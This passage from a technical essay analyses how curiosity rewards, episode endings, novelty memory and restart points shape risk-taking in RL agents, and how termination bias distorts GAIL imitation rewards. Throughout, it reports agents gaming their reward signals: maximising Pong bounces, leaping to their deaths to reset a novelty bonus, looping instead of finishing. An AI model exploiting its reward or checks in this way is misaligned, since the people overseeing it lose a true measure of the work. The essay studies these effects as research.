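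Under these conditions, most of the agents' scores still rose during training. Burda and colleagues found that curious agents beat a random agent in 75% of the Atari games (36 of 48) when their prediction features came from a network trained to infer the agent's actions, and in 70% when the features came from a frozen random network. Their appendix gives about 71% and 67% for most of training, so the exact share depends on when it is measured. The curious agents did worse than random play in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, and in some games they seemed to drive the score down.

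Burda and colleagues explain why the agent stays alive in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The longer the ball stays in play, the more complicated the pattern of remaining bricks becomes, and the more there is to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the uniform wall that the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore earns more curiosity reward by keeping the current game going.

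In Mario the agents did far better than in 2017. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, an agent trained on curiosity alone discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, so it presumably cleared the pit that stopped its predecessor. A version with 128 copies learned more slowly and ended lower, but Burda and colleagues plotted progress against network updates, and each update in the larger version used 16 times as much play. They credit the improvement over 2017 to training for a hundred times longer and to a better learning algorithm. The training time, the algorithm and probably the treatment of death all changed between the two studies, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

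In Pong against the computer opponent, the curious agent's episodes kept getting longer while its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising the number of times the ball bounced. In the two-player version, a single network controlled both paddles, so the score was meaningless and they measured episode length instead. Rallies grew longer until the game hit a limit of the Atari emulator, which began to cycle through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agent's actions. The policy then collapsed. The sudden jump in episode length at that point comes from this emulator fault, so only the steady growth before it is evidence of skill.

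A missed ball in Pong gives one side a point and starts a new rally from a familiar serve, so each point works like a small reset within the game. An agent trying only to avoid defeat would try to win points, because winning them postpones the moment when the opponent reaches 21. An agent that gets little curiosity reward from the serve has reason to avoid winning points as well as losing them. The flat score and growing episodes fit the second agent better. They also fit a simpler explanation, that every bounce is hard to predict and so gives a little curiosity reward by itself.

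### What score and episode length can show

Burda and colleagues measured scores, episode lengths, ball bounces and levels reached. They interpret the results to mean that the agents avoid dying because death leads back to a predictable opening. Testing this would require two sets of runs that differ only in whether the algorithm receives the end-of-episode signal, and the large-scale study contains no such pair. The algorithm did receive the signal in one group of runs, on five Atari games with sparse rewards. Those runs compared agents trained on the score with agents trained on the score plus a small curiosity reward. Both kinds of agent received the signal, so the comparison tests the effect of the curiosity reward, not of the signal. Burda and Edwards varied how endings were treated in their companion work on random network distillation.

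The large-scale study also has no direct count of deaths, though episode length can sometimes stand in for one. In a game that ends only when the player dies, the mean episode length is the number of steps played divided by the number of deaths, so an agent whose episodes have doubled in length dies half as often. This does not work if episodes can also end in victory or a time-out, and an agent can lengthen an episode by standing still in a safe place.

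Even an exact death rate doesn't measure how willing an agent is to take risks. Suppose two agents each die about once in every thousand steps. In that time, the first attempts ten jumps, each with a 10% chance of death, and the second attempts a hundred, each with a 1% chance. The second agent's jumps are safer either because it has learned to jump better or because it chooses easier ones. To separate skill from caution, a researcher needs to know which risks each agent turned down, and neither score nor episode length shows this. Comparing a curious agent with a random one doesn't help, since a random agent dies through lack of skill.

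Skill alone could account for much of the survival in Breakout. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 would count a reward 44 steps away at less than 1% of its full value. At Atari's usual speed, with each action repeated for four frames, 44 steps last about three seconds, so the agent would hardly take account of a game over before it was imminent. It could still learn to return the ball if the breaking bricks surprised it soon afterwards, and so it would live for a long time.

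The boring-restart account could easily be tested further in Breakout. The player has several lives, and the wall returns to its original state only when the last one is lost. Losing an earlier life just leads to a new serve. If the agent avoids dying because it would return to the familiar wall, it should guard its last life more carefully than its first. An agent that returns the ball because each hit is surprising should play about equally well on every life, apart from differences in the state of the wall. Burda and colleagues do not break down their results by life.

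The design of the games matters too. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and score agree so often because designers build games as a curriculum, laying out new material to lead the player through the task. In Mario the unseen scenery lies to the right, and Mario must stay alive to reach it. This is consistent with the boring-restart explanation, which needs the frontier to be more novel than the start, but it limits how widely that explanation applies. The caution would then come from curiosity combined with a particular kind of level, and the same reward would produce a different agent in a game whose novelty lay close to the start or on the way to death.

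### Agents that avoid surprise survive too

*SMiRL* (surprise-minimising reinforcement learning), by Berseth, Geng and colleagues, rewards an agent for reaching familiar states rather than novel ones. The method fits a simple statistical model to the states the agent has seen so far in the current episode. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the new state. The model starts afresh in every episode, so only states from the current episode affect what counts as familiar.

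Berseth and colleagues used a small Tetris board, 4 squares by 10, with pieces made of three squares. For each square, the model stores the share of past boards on which a block occupied it. If that share is 0.1, a block on the square adds ln 0.1, or −2.30, to the reward, while an empty square adds ln 0.9, or −0.11. Ten such squares would together add about −23 in one step if filled, or about −1 if empty. If the stack usually stays low, letting it rise therefore lowers the agent's reward well before the stack touches the top.

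The reward on this board is the logarithm of a probability, so it can never be positive. If the episode stopped at death, termination bias would push the agent to lose as fast as possible. Berseth and colleagues avoid this by continuing the episode to its fixed length of 100 steps. When the blocks reach the top, the board clears, but the model keeps all the states it has gathered. The agent can't escape the negative rewards by dying, and the researchers can count several deaths in one episode.

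After 2,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimising agent played almost perfectly and did not die, matching an agent trained on the game's own reward. It also learned to dodge fireballs in a Doom scenario nearly as well as an agent trained on the task. Survival alone does not show that these agents' reward was the reverse of curiosity, because an agent rewarded for each step alive, or for its score in a game where points take time to earn, would also be expected to survive.

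Boring restarts cannot explain why this agent survives. It is rewarded for familiarity, so it should welcome a return to the empty board, which it has already seen in this episode. It more likely survives because the crowded boards that precede a death earn it less reward.

Berseth and colleagues ran two curious agents on the same games, one using the prediction-error method of Pathak and colleagues and one using random network distillation. In Tetris both did worse as training went on, building more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows. This is evidence, from an experiment that counts deaths, against any general rule that curiosity makes agents careful. One possible reason is that at most 13 three-square pieces fit on the board at once, so an agent that has just died is never far from another crowded and unusual pattern. If the way back in the frontier example takes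 13 steps instead of 100, the reward lost by dying falls from 63.4 to 12.2, and the highest risk the agent accepts rises from 0.44 to 0.80. The patterns that lead to death are also among the strangest the game can show, so approaching death directly rewards a curious agent.

The same contrast appeared with a simulated humanoid robot. Berseth and colleagues started it at the edge of a cliff, moving forward at 1 metre per second, and recorded the share of episodes in which it fell. Surprise-minimising agents learned to brace themselves against the ground and stay on the cliff. Curious agents learned to jump off it, and on a moving treadmill they rolled around. These results are harder to interpret than the Tetris results. The general algorithm runs each episode to a fixed length, but Berseth and colleagues do not say whether a fall cut the episode short. If the episode continued after a fall,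 the agent could keep collecting reward for the odd positions of its tumbling body. If the fall ended the episode and the ending was worth zero, the novelty of the fall would have had to outweigh all the reward the agent gave up.

Curiosity could also help the humanoid stay upright. On the treadmill, the humanoid had difficulty learning to walk with the surprise-minimising reward alone. When Berseth and colleagues added a curiosity reward, it explored more ways of moving, walked better and stayed on the treadmill longer.

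## Experiments that change the curious agent's return, memory or restart point

In their 2018 companion paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues made the comparison missing from their large-scale study of the same year. They trained agents on curiosity alone in Montezuma's Revenge, with a curiosity return that either stopped at game over or continued past it. Other researchers have varied the memory that determines what counts as novel, or the place where the agent restarts, which also changes what an agent loses by dying.

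### Running the curiosity return past game over

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, guarded by moving skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges. An agent that acts at random escapes the first room once every few million steps. Burda and colleagues ran each setting five times for about two billion frames per run, roughly a year of play at normal speed. They recorded the game score and the number of rooms the agent found during training, but did not give the agent either number.

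Agents with a non-episodic return found more rooms and scored higher than agents with an episodic one. With γ = 0.999, one non-episodic run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700. Non-episodic agents found fewer rooms with γ = 0.99. The score rose even though the agents never saw it, because they had to collect keys to open doors to new rooms. Once picking up a key became routine, the agents had no reason to keep doing it, so their scores fluctuated.

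These results agree in direction with the frontier example, in which the highest acceptable risk of death is 0.33 with an episodic return, 0.44 with a non-episodic return at γ = 0.99, and 0.84 with a non-episodic return at γ = 0.999. But the number of rooms found over a whole run is close to what the non-episodic return measures, so an agent trained to find novelty across many episodes should find more rooms than one trained to find it within a single episode, even if it takes no more risks. Burda and colleagues did not count deaths or record which dangerous jumps the agents declined.

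Five runs is also a small sample for this game. In a footnote on another experiment, Burda and colleagues report that their results differed greatly when they repeated their best setting with ten new random seeds. They suggest that a few discrete choices, such as whether the agent turns left or right out of the first room, largely determine the results.

The game's spare lives make the comparison even less clear. Burda and colleagues did not treat a lost life as an ending, so even the episodic return continued until the last life was gone. After losing a life, the player reappears near the entrance to the same room. If that point is 20 steps from the frontier, D is 81.8 and the agent accepts a risk of up to 0.73. The true limit is lower because each lost life also brings game over closer. Still, an episodic agent should take risks fairly freely until its last life, then become much more careful,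 so the two kinds of agent should differ mainly on that life.

### Adding the score

Burda and colleagues then added the game score as a reward, with a return that always stopped at game over. They estimated the two returns separately, so they could vary the curiosity return alone. The agent again found more rooms with a non-episodic curiosity return, but the difference was smaller and the average scores were similar. They suggest that the score reward preserves useful behaviour that the agent would otherwise lose as its curiosity reward fades.

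Another reason may be that adding expected score narrows the gap between the two agents' highest acceptable risks. In the frontier example, adding 20 points lowers the highest acceptable risk from 0.44 to 0.37 for the non-episodic agent and from 0.33 to 0.29 for the episodic agent, so the gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.08.

Having two value estimates did not help in itself. When both returns were episodic, an agent with a single combined estimate did slightly better, contrary to what Burda and colleagues had expected.

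Raising the score's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance. Raising curiosity's discount factor to 0.999 as well made performance worse, although the same change had led to more rooms when curiosity was the only reward. One possible explanation is that a non-episodic agent with γ = 0.999 loses little return by having to walk back from the start, so it takes more risks. This may help an agent that only looks for new rooms but hurt one that also has points to lose. Burda and colleagues did not test this explanation.

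### An episodic agent that found more rooms

In *BYOL-Explore* (2022), Guo, Thakoor and colleagues trained an agent whose curiosity reward is its error in predicting its own learned summary of future screens. They used an episodic curiosity return, which they noted is the harder setting because a non-episodic return makes the agent less risk-averse. Their agent still found more than 20 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge on average over three runs without using the game's score. They give 17 rooms as the best published result for random network distillation.

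An episodic return therefore doesn't prevent wide exploration. The two studies also used different learning algorithms and curiosity rewards, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of the return. Guo and colleagues come closer to isolating that effect with their own version of random network distillation. With an episodic return, their agent found fewer rooms than the published non-episodic agents, as they expected. With a recurrent policy, a network that carries information from one step to the next, it matched the published result despite the episodic return, though they do not explain why.

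*BYOL-Explore* subtracts a running average from the curiosity reward and replaces any negative result with zero, so that the agent concentrates on the most surprising parts of the game. The subtraction may make an episodic agent bolder, because when the ending is worth zero, subtracting a constant reduces what the agent loses by dying. In the frontier example, subtracting 0.5 per step raised the highest acceptable risk from 0.33 to 0.50. Because the reward cannot fall below zero, the agent never has negative rewards to escape by dying.

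Guo and colleagues do not describe the subtraction as a way to change risk-taking. Agents trained on both curiosity and score did about as well without it on average across ten Atari games, but much worse in a few, including Montezuma's Revenge. The worse results in those games are consistent with subtraction encouraging useful risks, but they fit the intended explanation equally well.

### Wiping the novelty memory

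So far, the memory of what the agent has seen has lasted for all of training. Researchers call novelty judged against such a memory lifelong, or global. Episodic novelty uses a memory that starts empty in each episode, so a familiar corridor counts as new again on the first visit. Episodic novelty is separate from an episodic return, because the memory determines the size of the curiosity reward at each step and the return determines which steps' rewards are added up.

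The boring-restart explanation depends on lifelong memory, because wiping the memory when the agent dies makes the starting area novel again. In the frontier example, the agent gets no reward on the 100-step walk back through familiar rooms, so dying lowers its return by 63.4. With a wiped memory, it gets a reward of 1 for each step of the walk, the same as at the frontier. D then equals V, so dying doesn't lower the return and the agent accepts any jump with some chance of success.

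Dying can even increase the agent's return, because the agent uses up the novelty around it as an episode goes on. If the reward at the frontier has fallen to 0.5 per step and the restart gives a reward of 1, V is 50 and D is 81.7, so the agent gains 31.7 by dying. All this assumes a non-episodic return. With an episodic return, D stays at 0 because the agent never collects the rewards that follow the wipe.

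Stanton and Clune (2018), in *Deep Curiosity Search*, tested clearing the agent's memory of visited places at different times. They divided each room of Montezuma's Revenge into a grid of tiles and gave the agent a reward of 1 the first time it touched each tile, in addition to the game score. In the main version, they cleared the grid at the start of each new game but not when the agent lost a life. Over 25 runs, the median score was 3,500, and the best agent explored 15 rooms.

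Two variants scored nothing. In one, the grid was never cleared, so each tile gave a reward only once in all of training. Stanton and Clune believe this reward disappeared too quickly for the agent to learn from it. In the other, the grid was cleared after every lost life. Videos showed these agents making "suicidal leaps", which earned reward for the tiles touched on the way down, lost a life and so cleared the grid for the next leap.

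Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each new tile it touches. A careful agent that touches a new tile every five steps has a discounted return of 19.6 at γ = 0.99. A leaping agent touches three new tiles in three steps, dies, and waits seven steps before it can move again. If the return continues past the lost life and the tiles count as new again after each death, endless leaping returns 31.1, so the agent leaps. If the return stops at the lost life, a leap returns only 2.97, so the agent should be careful. If the tiles stay marked until the whole game ends, a second leap from the same spot earns no reward under either return.

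Stanton and Clune do not say whether the return included rewards from after a lost life. The leaps suggest that it did, but the agent may instead never have learned to play carefully, since it could earn the reward for a leap immediately but would need more skill to explore safely. In either case, changing only the memory turned an agent that explored 15 rooms at its best into one that jumped off ledges.

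### Never Give Up

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined novelty within an episode with novelty over the whole of training. Their agent stores a short numerical summary of each screen it sees and empties this store at the start of each episode. Its episodic reward is roughly 1/√n, where n is how often the agent has already met similar screens in the current episode. The agent multiplies this reward by a lifelong factor between 1 and 5, which random network distillation makes larger for screens that are unfamiliar over the whole of training.

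Because the lifelong factor never drops below 1, the agent receives at least the full episodic novelty bonus in the starting area at the beginning of every episode, however often it has been there. Under a non-episodic return, the agent would therefore lose little reward by dying when the factor was near 1, as it would be late in training.

Badia and colleagues seem to avoid this because their return stops at the end of the episode. They do not say so directly, but they trained the agent on stored 80-step sequences that never cross from one episode into the next, so no sequence includes both a game over and the fresh rewards that follow it. As in the random network distillation experiments, losing a life did not end the return.

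The table applies the frontier example to each combination of memory and return, assuming the walk back from the start takes 100 steps.

| Novelty memory | Curiosity return | Price of death | Highest risk accepted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept throughout training | Stops at the ending | 100 | 0.33 | Episodic agents of Burda and colleagues; Guo and colleagues |
| Kept throughout training | Runs through the reset | 63.4 | 0.44 | Non-episodic agents of Burda and colleagues |
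| Wiped at each ending | Stops at the ending | 100 | 0.33 | Badia and colleagues |
| Wiped at each ending | Runs through the reset | 0 | Any risk short of certain death | Possibly the leaping agents of Stanton and Clune |

Badia and colleagues also tested agents in a maze where a boring restart cannot explain their caution. The walls change colour at random at every step, and touching one ends the episode. Each episode has a new maze, so the restart offers at least as much novelty as the place where the agent died. The agents received only curiosity rewards. All of them learned to avoid the walls, including those that explored badly and just moved back and forth between two squares while the colours changed.

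Survival bias is the more likely cause. However, the experiment is weak evidence about risk because touching a wall never brings any benefit, so a cautious agent would behave the same way as one that merely prefers to keep collecting reward.

Survival bias also complicates the Breakout result in the same paper. Trained without the game score, the agent averaged 383 points, compared with about 30 for a human player. Badia and colleagues attribute this to a curious policy that learns to survive. In the large-scale study, agents survived in Breakout when the algorithm received no signal that an episode had ended. That result is better evidence that the agents avoided the familiar opening wall.

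In another experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, Badia and colleagues kept the episodic memory for three episodes before wiping it. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and any key opens any door. The agent needs two keys for the last two doors, so it has to leave easier doors closed, which the agents of Burda and colleagues rarely did. In this experiment the agent received its exact position, room, level and number of keys instead of a learned summary. By the end of training it averaged 14,660 points in the first episode after a wipe and 34,040 in the third. It tried a different combination of keys and doors in each episode because repeating an earlier route earned less reward.

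In the third episode, the familiar route gives little reward, but the rewards beyond an untried door are intact. V therefore falls while W does not, so the agent should accept more risk to get through that door. The scores are consistent with this, but they do not show how often the agent died.

### Later bonuses that combine the two memories

Researchers still use both kinds of novelty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a study of curiosity rewards that resist random noise, separates methods that reward prediction errors from those that reward states new within the episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes a similar division. It cites work by Henaff and colleagues from 2022 and 2023 for the claim that episodic bonuses drive performance in procedurally generated environments, where each episode has a new layout. There, lifelong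 novelty gives the agent little information about which parts of the current layout it has already explored.

The 2026 study tests two bonuses that treat the starting area differently. The first, E3B, keeps a matrix C that summarises the features of all observations in the current episode. For an observation with features φ, the bonus is

φᵀC⁻¹φ,

and C goes back to its initial value, λ times the identity matrix, at the start of each episode. If every position has its own feature, the bonus is 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of earlier visits in the episode. With λ = 0.1, a position pays 10 on the first visit, 0.91 on the second and 0.48 on the third. After a reset it pays 10 again.

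The other bonus, NovelD, rewards the agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one. It measures familiarity by lifelong novelty and rewards only the first visit to a state in each episode. The starting area still gives little bonus after a reset, because its lifelong novelty is low and hardly changes from one step to the next. If the return continues through the reset, an agent with NovelD should therefore lose more by dying than an agent with E3B, even though both bonuses have an episodic component. This difference disappears under an episodic return.

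*ELEMENT* (2024) combines a lifelong reward with a reward for the variety of states in an episode, measured by their entropy. If an agent visits m different states equally often, the entropy is ln m, which is 2.3 for 10 states, 3.0 for 20 and 5.3 for 200. Doubling the number of states always adds 0.69, so an agent loses much more reward per state it might still have found by dying after 10 states than by dying after 100. On the entropy reward alone, an agent should be more careful at the start of an episode than later.

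### Restarting at the frontier with Go-Explore

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019 and developed further in a 2021 paper in *Nature*, changes where the agent restarts. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It picks a saved situation, restores the simulator to that state, explores from there with random actions, and saves anything new it finds. If the player dies, the algorithm restores another saved state.

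The saved states address a problem called detachment. As Badia and colleagues describe it, an agent with a lifelong novelty bonus may leave a route before learning all it could there. By then it has used up the novelty along the way, so it has little reason to return. An archive stores the end of the abandoned route even after the path there has lost its novelty.

In the frontier example, an agent that restarts one step from the frontier accepts a risk of dying of up to 0.98. Go-Explore can take even greater risks in its first phase, because its random actions don't depend on an estimate of what the agent would lose by dying. A death wastes only the steps since the last restoration. If a jump succeeds once in a thousand tries, the algorithm can try it a thousand times from the same ledge.

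An agent without saved states has to make the walk back, which can itself be dangerous. Suppose the agent survives the 100-step walk with probability q, and otherwise dies halfway and starts again. Then

D = qγ¹⁰⁰V + (1 − q)γ⁵⁰D.

If q is 1, D is 36.6 and the highest acceptable risk at the frontier is 0.44, as before. If q is 0.5, D falls to 26.2 and the acceptable risk to 0.40. If q is 0.1, D is 8.0 and the acceptable risk is 0.35, close to the 0.33 of an agent whose return stops at death. In a game as dangerous as Montezuma's Revenge, a non-episodic return may therefore make an agent only slightly bolder until it has learned to get back to the frontier reliably. Restoring a saved state removes the length and danger of the walk back.

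Random exploration from saved states produces a sequence of actions that may work only once. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, which trains a policy to repeat the best sequences reliably when the game adds randomness. This policy has to survive the whole route, so the recklessness of the first phase need not carry over to it. The 2021 paper also describes a version that trains a policy to return to a chosen situation instead of restoring it, which means failure again has some consequences. Another drawback, according to Guo and colleagues, is that storing a varied set of states to return to requires environment-specific settings.

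### Dancing with skulls

Curiosity can draw agents toward dangerous objects even when they have no points to gain. Burda and colleagues saw this in agents trained on both score and curiosity. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off vanishing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in Pitfall!, a jungle game with many hazards. The researchers call this "dancing with skulls" and suggest it happens because dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

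This behaviour does not contradict the arithmetic. Suppose the agent has visited a safe spot 10,000 times and the space above the skull 100 times. With a visit-count reward, the safe spot pays 0.01 per step and the skull pays 0.1. Staying at the safe spot is worth 1. If each step of the dance kills with probability δ and the return stops at death, the dance is worth

0.1/(1 − 0.99(1 − δ)).

This is more than 1 as long as δ is below about 0.09, so even an episodic agent should accept a 9% chance of dying at every step rather than stand still. For an agent that has learned to jump well enough to die once in a thousand steps, dancing has a value of 9.1, nine times the value of staying safe. The example ignores that the reward fades as the agent dances, which would eventually make the skull dull as well.

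The timing also fits. While the agent still expects to earn points, dying forfeits them. Once it has collected them, it has only curiosity reward left to lose, and in these experiments its curiosity return continued after death and reset. The agent can therefore be good at avoiding death and still seek out danger. To find out whether it is also reckless, Burda and colleagues would have needed to record how often the dance killed it.

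Badia and colleagues mention the same behaviour as one of three possible reasons why the lifelong factor hurt their agents in Pitfall!. They also suggest that many rooms look alike, which reduces the reward for finding new ones, and that the on-screen timer makes familiar rooms look new. They did not test the three explanations separately. A single-policy version of their agent averaged 15,200 points without the factor and 9,400 with it, although the scores varied widely between runs.

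### When death itself is new

Burda and colleagues found reward spikes at lost lives in one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, the first in which the agent picked up a torch. They labelled 21 moments in it, including four lost lives and eight narrow escapes from an enemy, which also produced spikes. The escapes were twice as common as the lost lives and the agent lost nothing in them, which may be why it dances with skulls instead of running into them. One episode, chosen because something rare happened in it, cannot show how large these spikes are on average.

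The way a game displays death also affects how much risk a curious agent accepts. In Super Mario Bros. the screen goes black when Mario dies, and the level then reappears from the beginning. Both change almost the whole image at once, whereas an ordinary step moves a few figures and scrolls the background. If the first death earns a bonus of 30, thirty times the reward for a step at the frontier, and the walk back takes 100 steps, D rises from 36.6 to 66.6 and the highest acceptable risk from 0.44 to 0.60. If the bonus is divided by the square root of the number of deaths, as in count-based exploration, the 25th death earns 6 and the highest acceptable risk falls to 0.47.

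The bonus may not shrink if the agent cannot predict whether it will die. Burda and colleagues ran their games with sticky actions, which means that with probability 0.25 the emulator repeats the agent's last action and ignores the new one. Imagine an agent at the edge of a pit, where a repeated step would kill it and the new action would save it. A network that predicts the next image does best, on squared error, by predicting a blend of the two outcomes in proportion to their chances. If the squared distance between the images is 100, the average error is

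0.25 × 0.75 × 100 = 18.75

however long the network trains. The error is 56.25 when the agent dies and 6.25 when it survives, so the agent gets nine times as much reward for dying.

Burda and colleagues observed this effect at a different boundary. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen of Montezuma's Revenge ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions meant it could not predict whether its next step would cross the doorway. Its final average score was 400, compared with 8,152 for an agent that used random network distillation, which does not reward chance outcomes in this way.

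Random variety can also keep death novel for an agent that counts visits. Viteri and colleagues, whose surprise-seeking agent kept a random display running, show that an agent with a count-based bonus also prefers to keep it running, because the display spreads the agent's visits over more observations. With a reward of 1/√n for the nth visit, a hundred visits to one identical death screen give a total reward of 18.6, but a hundred deaths spread equally over ten different screens give 50.2. This could help explain why curious agents did badly in Tetris, where the board looks different almost every time the agent loses.

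A reward for learning progress would treat these cases differently, because it depends on how much the prediction improves rather than on the size of the error. The network soon learns the odds at the edge of the pit, after which its predictions cannot improve and the reward stops. In 2018, Burda and colleagues considered such rewards too computationally demanding to use at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* presented a method that monitors learning progress in 2025. With this kind of reward, a death that always leads back to the same opening should stop earning reward even when its timing is random, while the agent can still learn from a death that leads to a new level.

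## Experiments in which the ending alone shapes behaviour

In the game experiments, a dull, familiar restart and an ending worth zero could each explain why a curious agent avoids death. Researchers working on imitation, human supervision and learning from recorded data have studied the effect of the ending's value alone. Their agents receive no curiosity reward, so a familiar restart does not affect them.

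### An expert to copy and a reward for looping

In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert instead of from a reward that the task supplies. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a network called the discriminator to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward the more expert-like its steps look. One common formula for the reward is

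−log(1 − D),

which is never negative. The usual code also gives the ending a value of zero.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can go wrong in a task with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent can also step back from state 2 to state 1. Suppose it does this once, following the path 1, 2, 1, 2, goal.

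Half of the expert's steps are moves from 1 to 2, and so are half of the agent's, so the best possible discriminator gives this move D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D = 0 there. With natural logarithms, the three moves pay 0.693, 1.099 and 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which shrink every reward by the same factor and leave the comparison unchanged.) At γ = 0.99 the two routes return

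- expert's route: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78
- route with one detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.693 + 0.970 × 1.099 = 2.44

The detour returns 37% more than the expert's route, although one of its steps gives no reward. The expert's route would return more only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for moving to the goal, but it is 63%. Finishing lowers the agent's return because the goal gives a reward only once, while each lap gives more reward.

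The discriminator keeps training as the agent changes, so these rewards hold only at one point in training. If the agent circled forever, only the expert would make the move to the goal, and the reward for that move would grow without limit, though in practice programmers cap it. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated when looping is worth more than finishing if every expert move earns a fixed reward R and any other move earns 0. One step from the goal, the agent can finish for R, or alternate forever between a wrong move and a right one for γR/(1 − γ²). Looping is worth at least as much as finishing once γ reaches 0.618, and about 50 times as much at γ = 0.99.

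### A reward that teaches survival without any teaching

The same bias can help when the task is to stay alive. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that must move forward without falling, and a fall ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on it with a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 at every step, so every step gave the same positive reward. The agent used no demonstrations but reached episode scores of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and higher than that of a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

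The standard Hopper task gives a point for each step upright and lasts at most 1,000 steps, so an agent could score about 1,000 just by not falling over. The constant reward contained no information about hopping and, together with the zero after a fall, only made longer episodes worth more. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that a good score in such a task is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned the expert's aims. The same doubt applies to a curious agent that survives under an episodic return.

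Another common reward, log D, is never positive. It suits tasks that the agent should finish quickly, but in tasks like Hopper it makes the agent collapse, because a fall ends the episode and stops the negative rewards. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that it is still biased early in training. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so most of its steps earn negative rewards and it learns to end the episode.

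Their repair gives the ending a value that the algorithm learns. After the last real step, the code adds an absorbing state, marked by an extra input set to 1 while every other input is 0. The discriminator sees this state in the expert's recordings and in the agent's, and assigns it a reward like any other. The value of an ending is then

r(last step) + γ × r(absorbing state)/(1 − γ).

Kostrikov and colleagues found this closed formula much less stable than letting the algorithm bootstrap from the absorbing state, so they did the latter.

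In the three-state example, suppose the discriminator cannot tell the two absorbing states apart and outputs 0.5 for both. The agent then receives a reward of 0.693 per step forever after finishing, a discounted total of 69.3. The expert's route has a return of 69.7 and the detour 69.0. The expert's route is better because the agent keeps receiving reward after reaching the goal, while the detour includes a step with no reward.

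The repair also worked on a simulated robot arm, which had to touch one of three blocks as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. The agent learned from demonstrations by people using a virtual-reality headset. It failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, when the reward was always positive and the ending was worth zero, but learned quickly when the reward for the absorbing state was learned.

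### One algorithm with opposite biases

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the three-state example into a pair of tests. The agent can move between two states for up to ten steps, and from one of them it can move to a third state that ends the episode. Every state gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep moving between the first two until time runs out, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave as soon as it can. The agent does not see these rewards and has to infer what to do from an expert that behaves optimally.

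Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL, with 15 random seeds each. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random play on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse, so the ranking of the implementations depended on the test. All three learned from the same kind of demonstrations of the right behaviour, but in each, the sign of the learned reward outweighed the demonstrations in one of the two tests.

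An algorithm that learns a reward from preferences between clips of behaviour gave mixed results, matching the expert in some runs and acting at random in others. It compared clips of equal length, and every state in a given test gives the same reward, so all clips scored the same. The preferences therefore contained no information, and the reward network kept the values its random starting weights gave it. Whether the agent left early or stayed was a matter of chance, because these preferences leave a constant in the learned reward undetermined.

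### When a task can end in several ways

Kostrikov and colleagues tested their repair on tasks where the ending is either always a failure, as in Hopper, or always a success, as with the robot arm. Jena and colleagues argue that the repair fails when some endings are successes and others are failures. The absorbing state looks the same however the agent reached it, so its reward cannot depend on which ending occurred. In the three-state example, about 97% of the expert's repaired return comes from the absorbing state. If an agent in this example reached a wrong ending and the discriminator recognised the mistake, the agent would lose the reward for one or two moves, out of a total return of about 70.

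They tested this in small grid worlds. In Empty the agent walks to a goal square, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. Nothing else ends the episode in either of these. In the remaining three, the agent can end the episode by failing:

- GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success.
- RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, which counts only if it has opened the red one before.
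- DistShift ends at the goal or in lava.

The agents learned from 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. The table shows the share of test episodes in which they completed the task, over three random seeds with 20 episodes per seed.

| Reward per step | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
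| Always negative, discriminator untrained | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Either sign, log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The agents with always-positive rewards kept their episodes going until the time limit. The untrained discriminator in the third row gives a constant penalty per step, which was enough to solve Empty, where an agent can stop losing reward only by reaching the goal. Jena and colleagues explain that in GoToDoor the agent with this penalty heads for the nearest door, which is the red one a quarter of the time. (Their results table gives a success rate of 0.38, while their text gives 0.25.) In RedBlueDoors the agent never succeeded, presumably because it went straight for the blue door.

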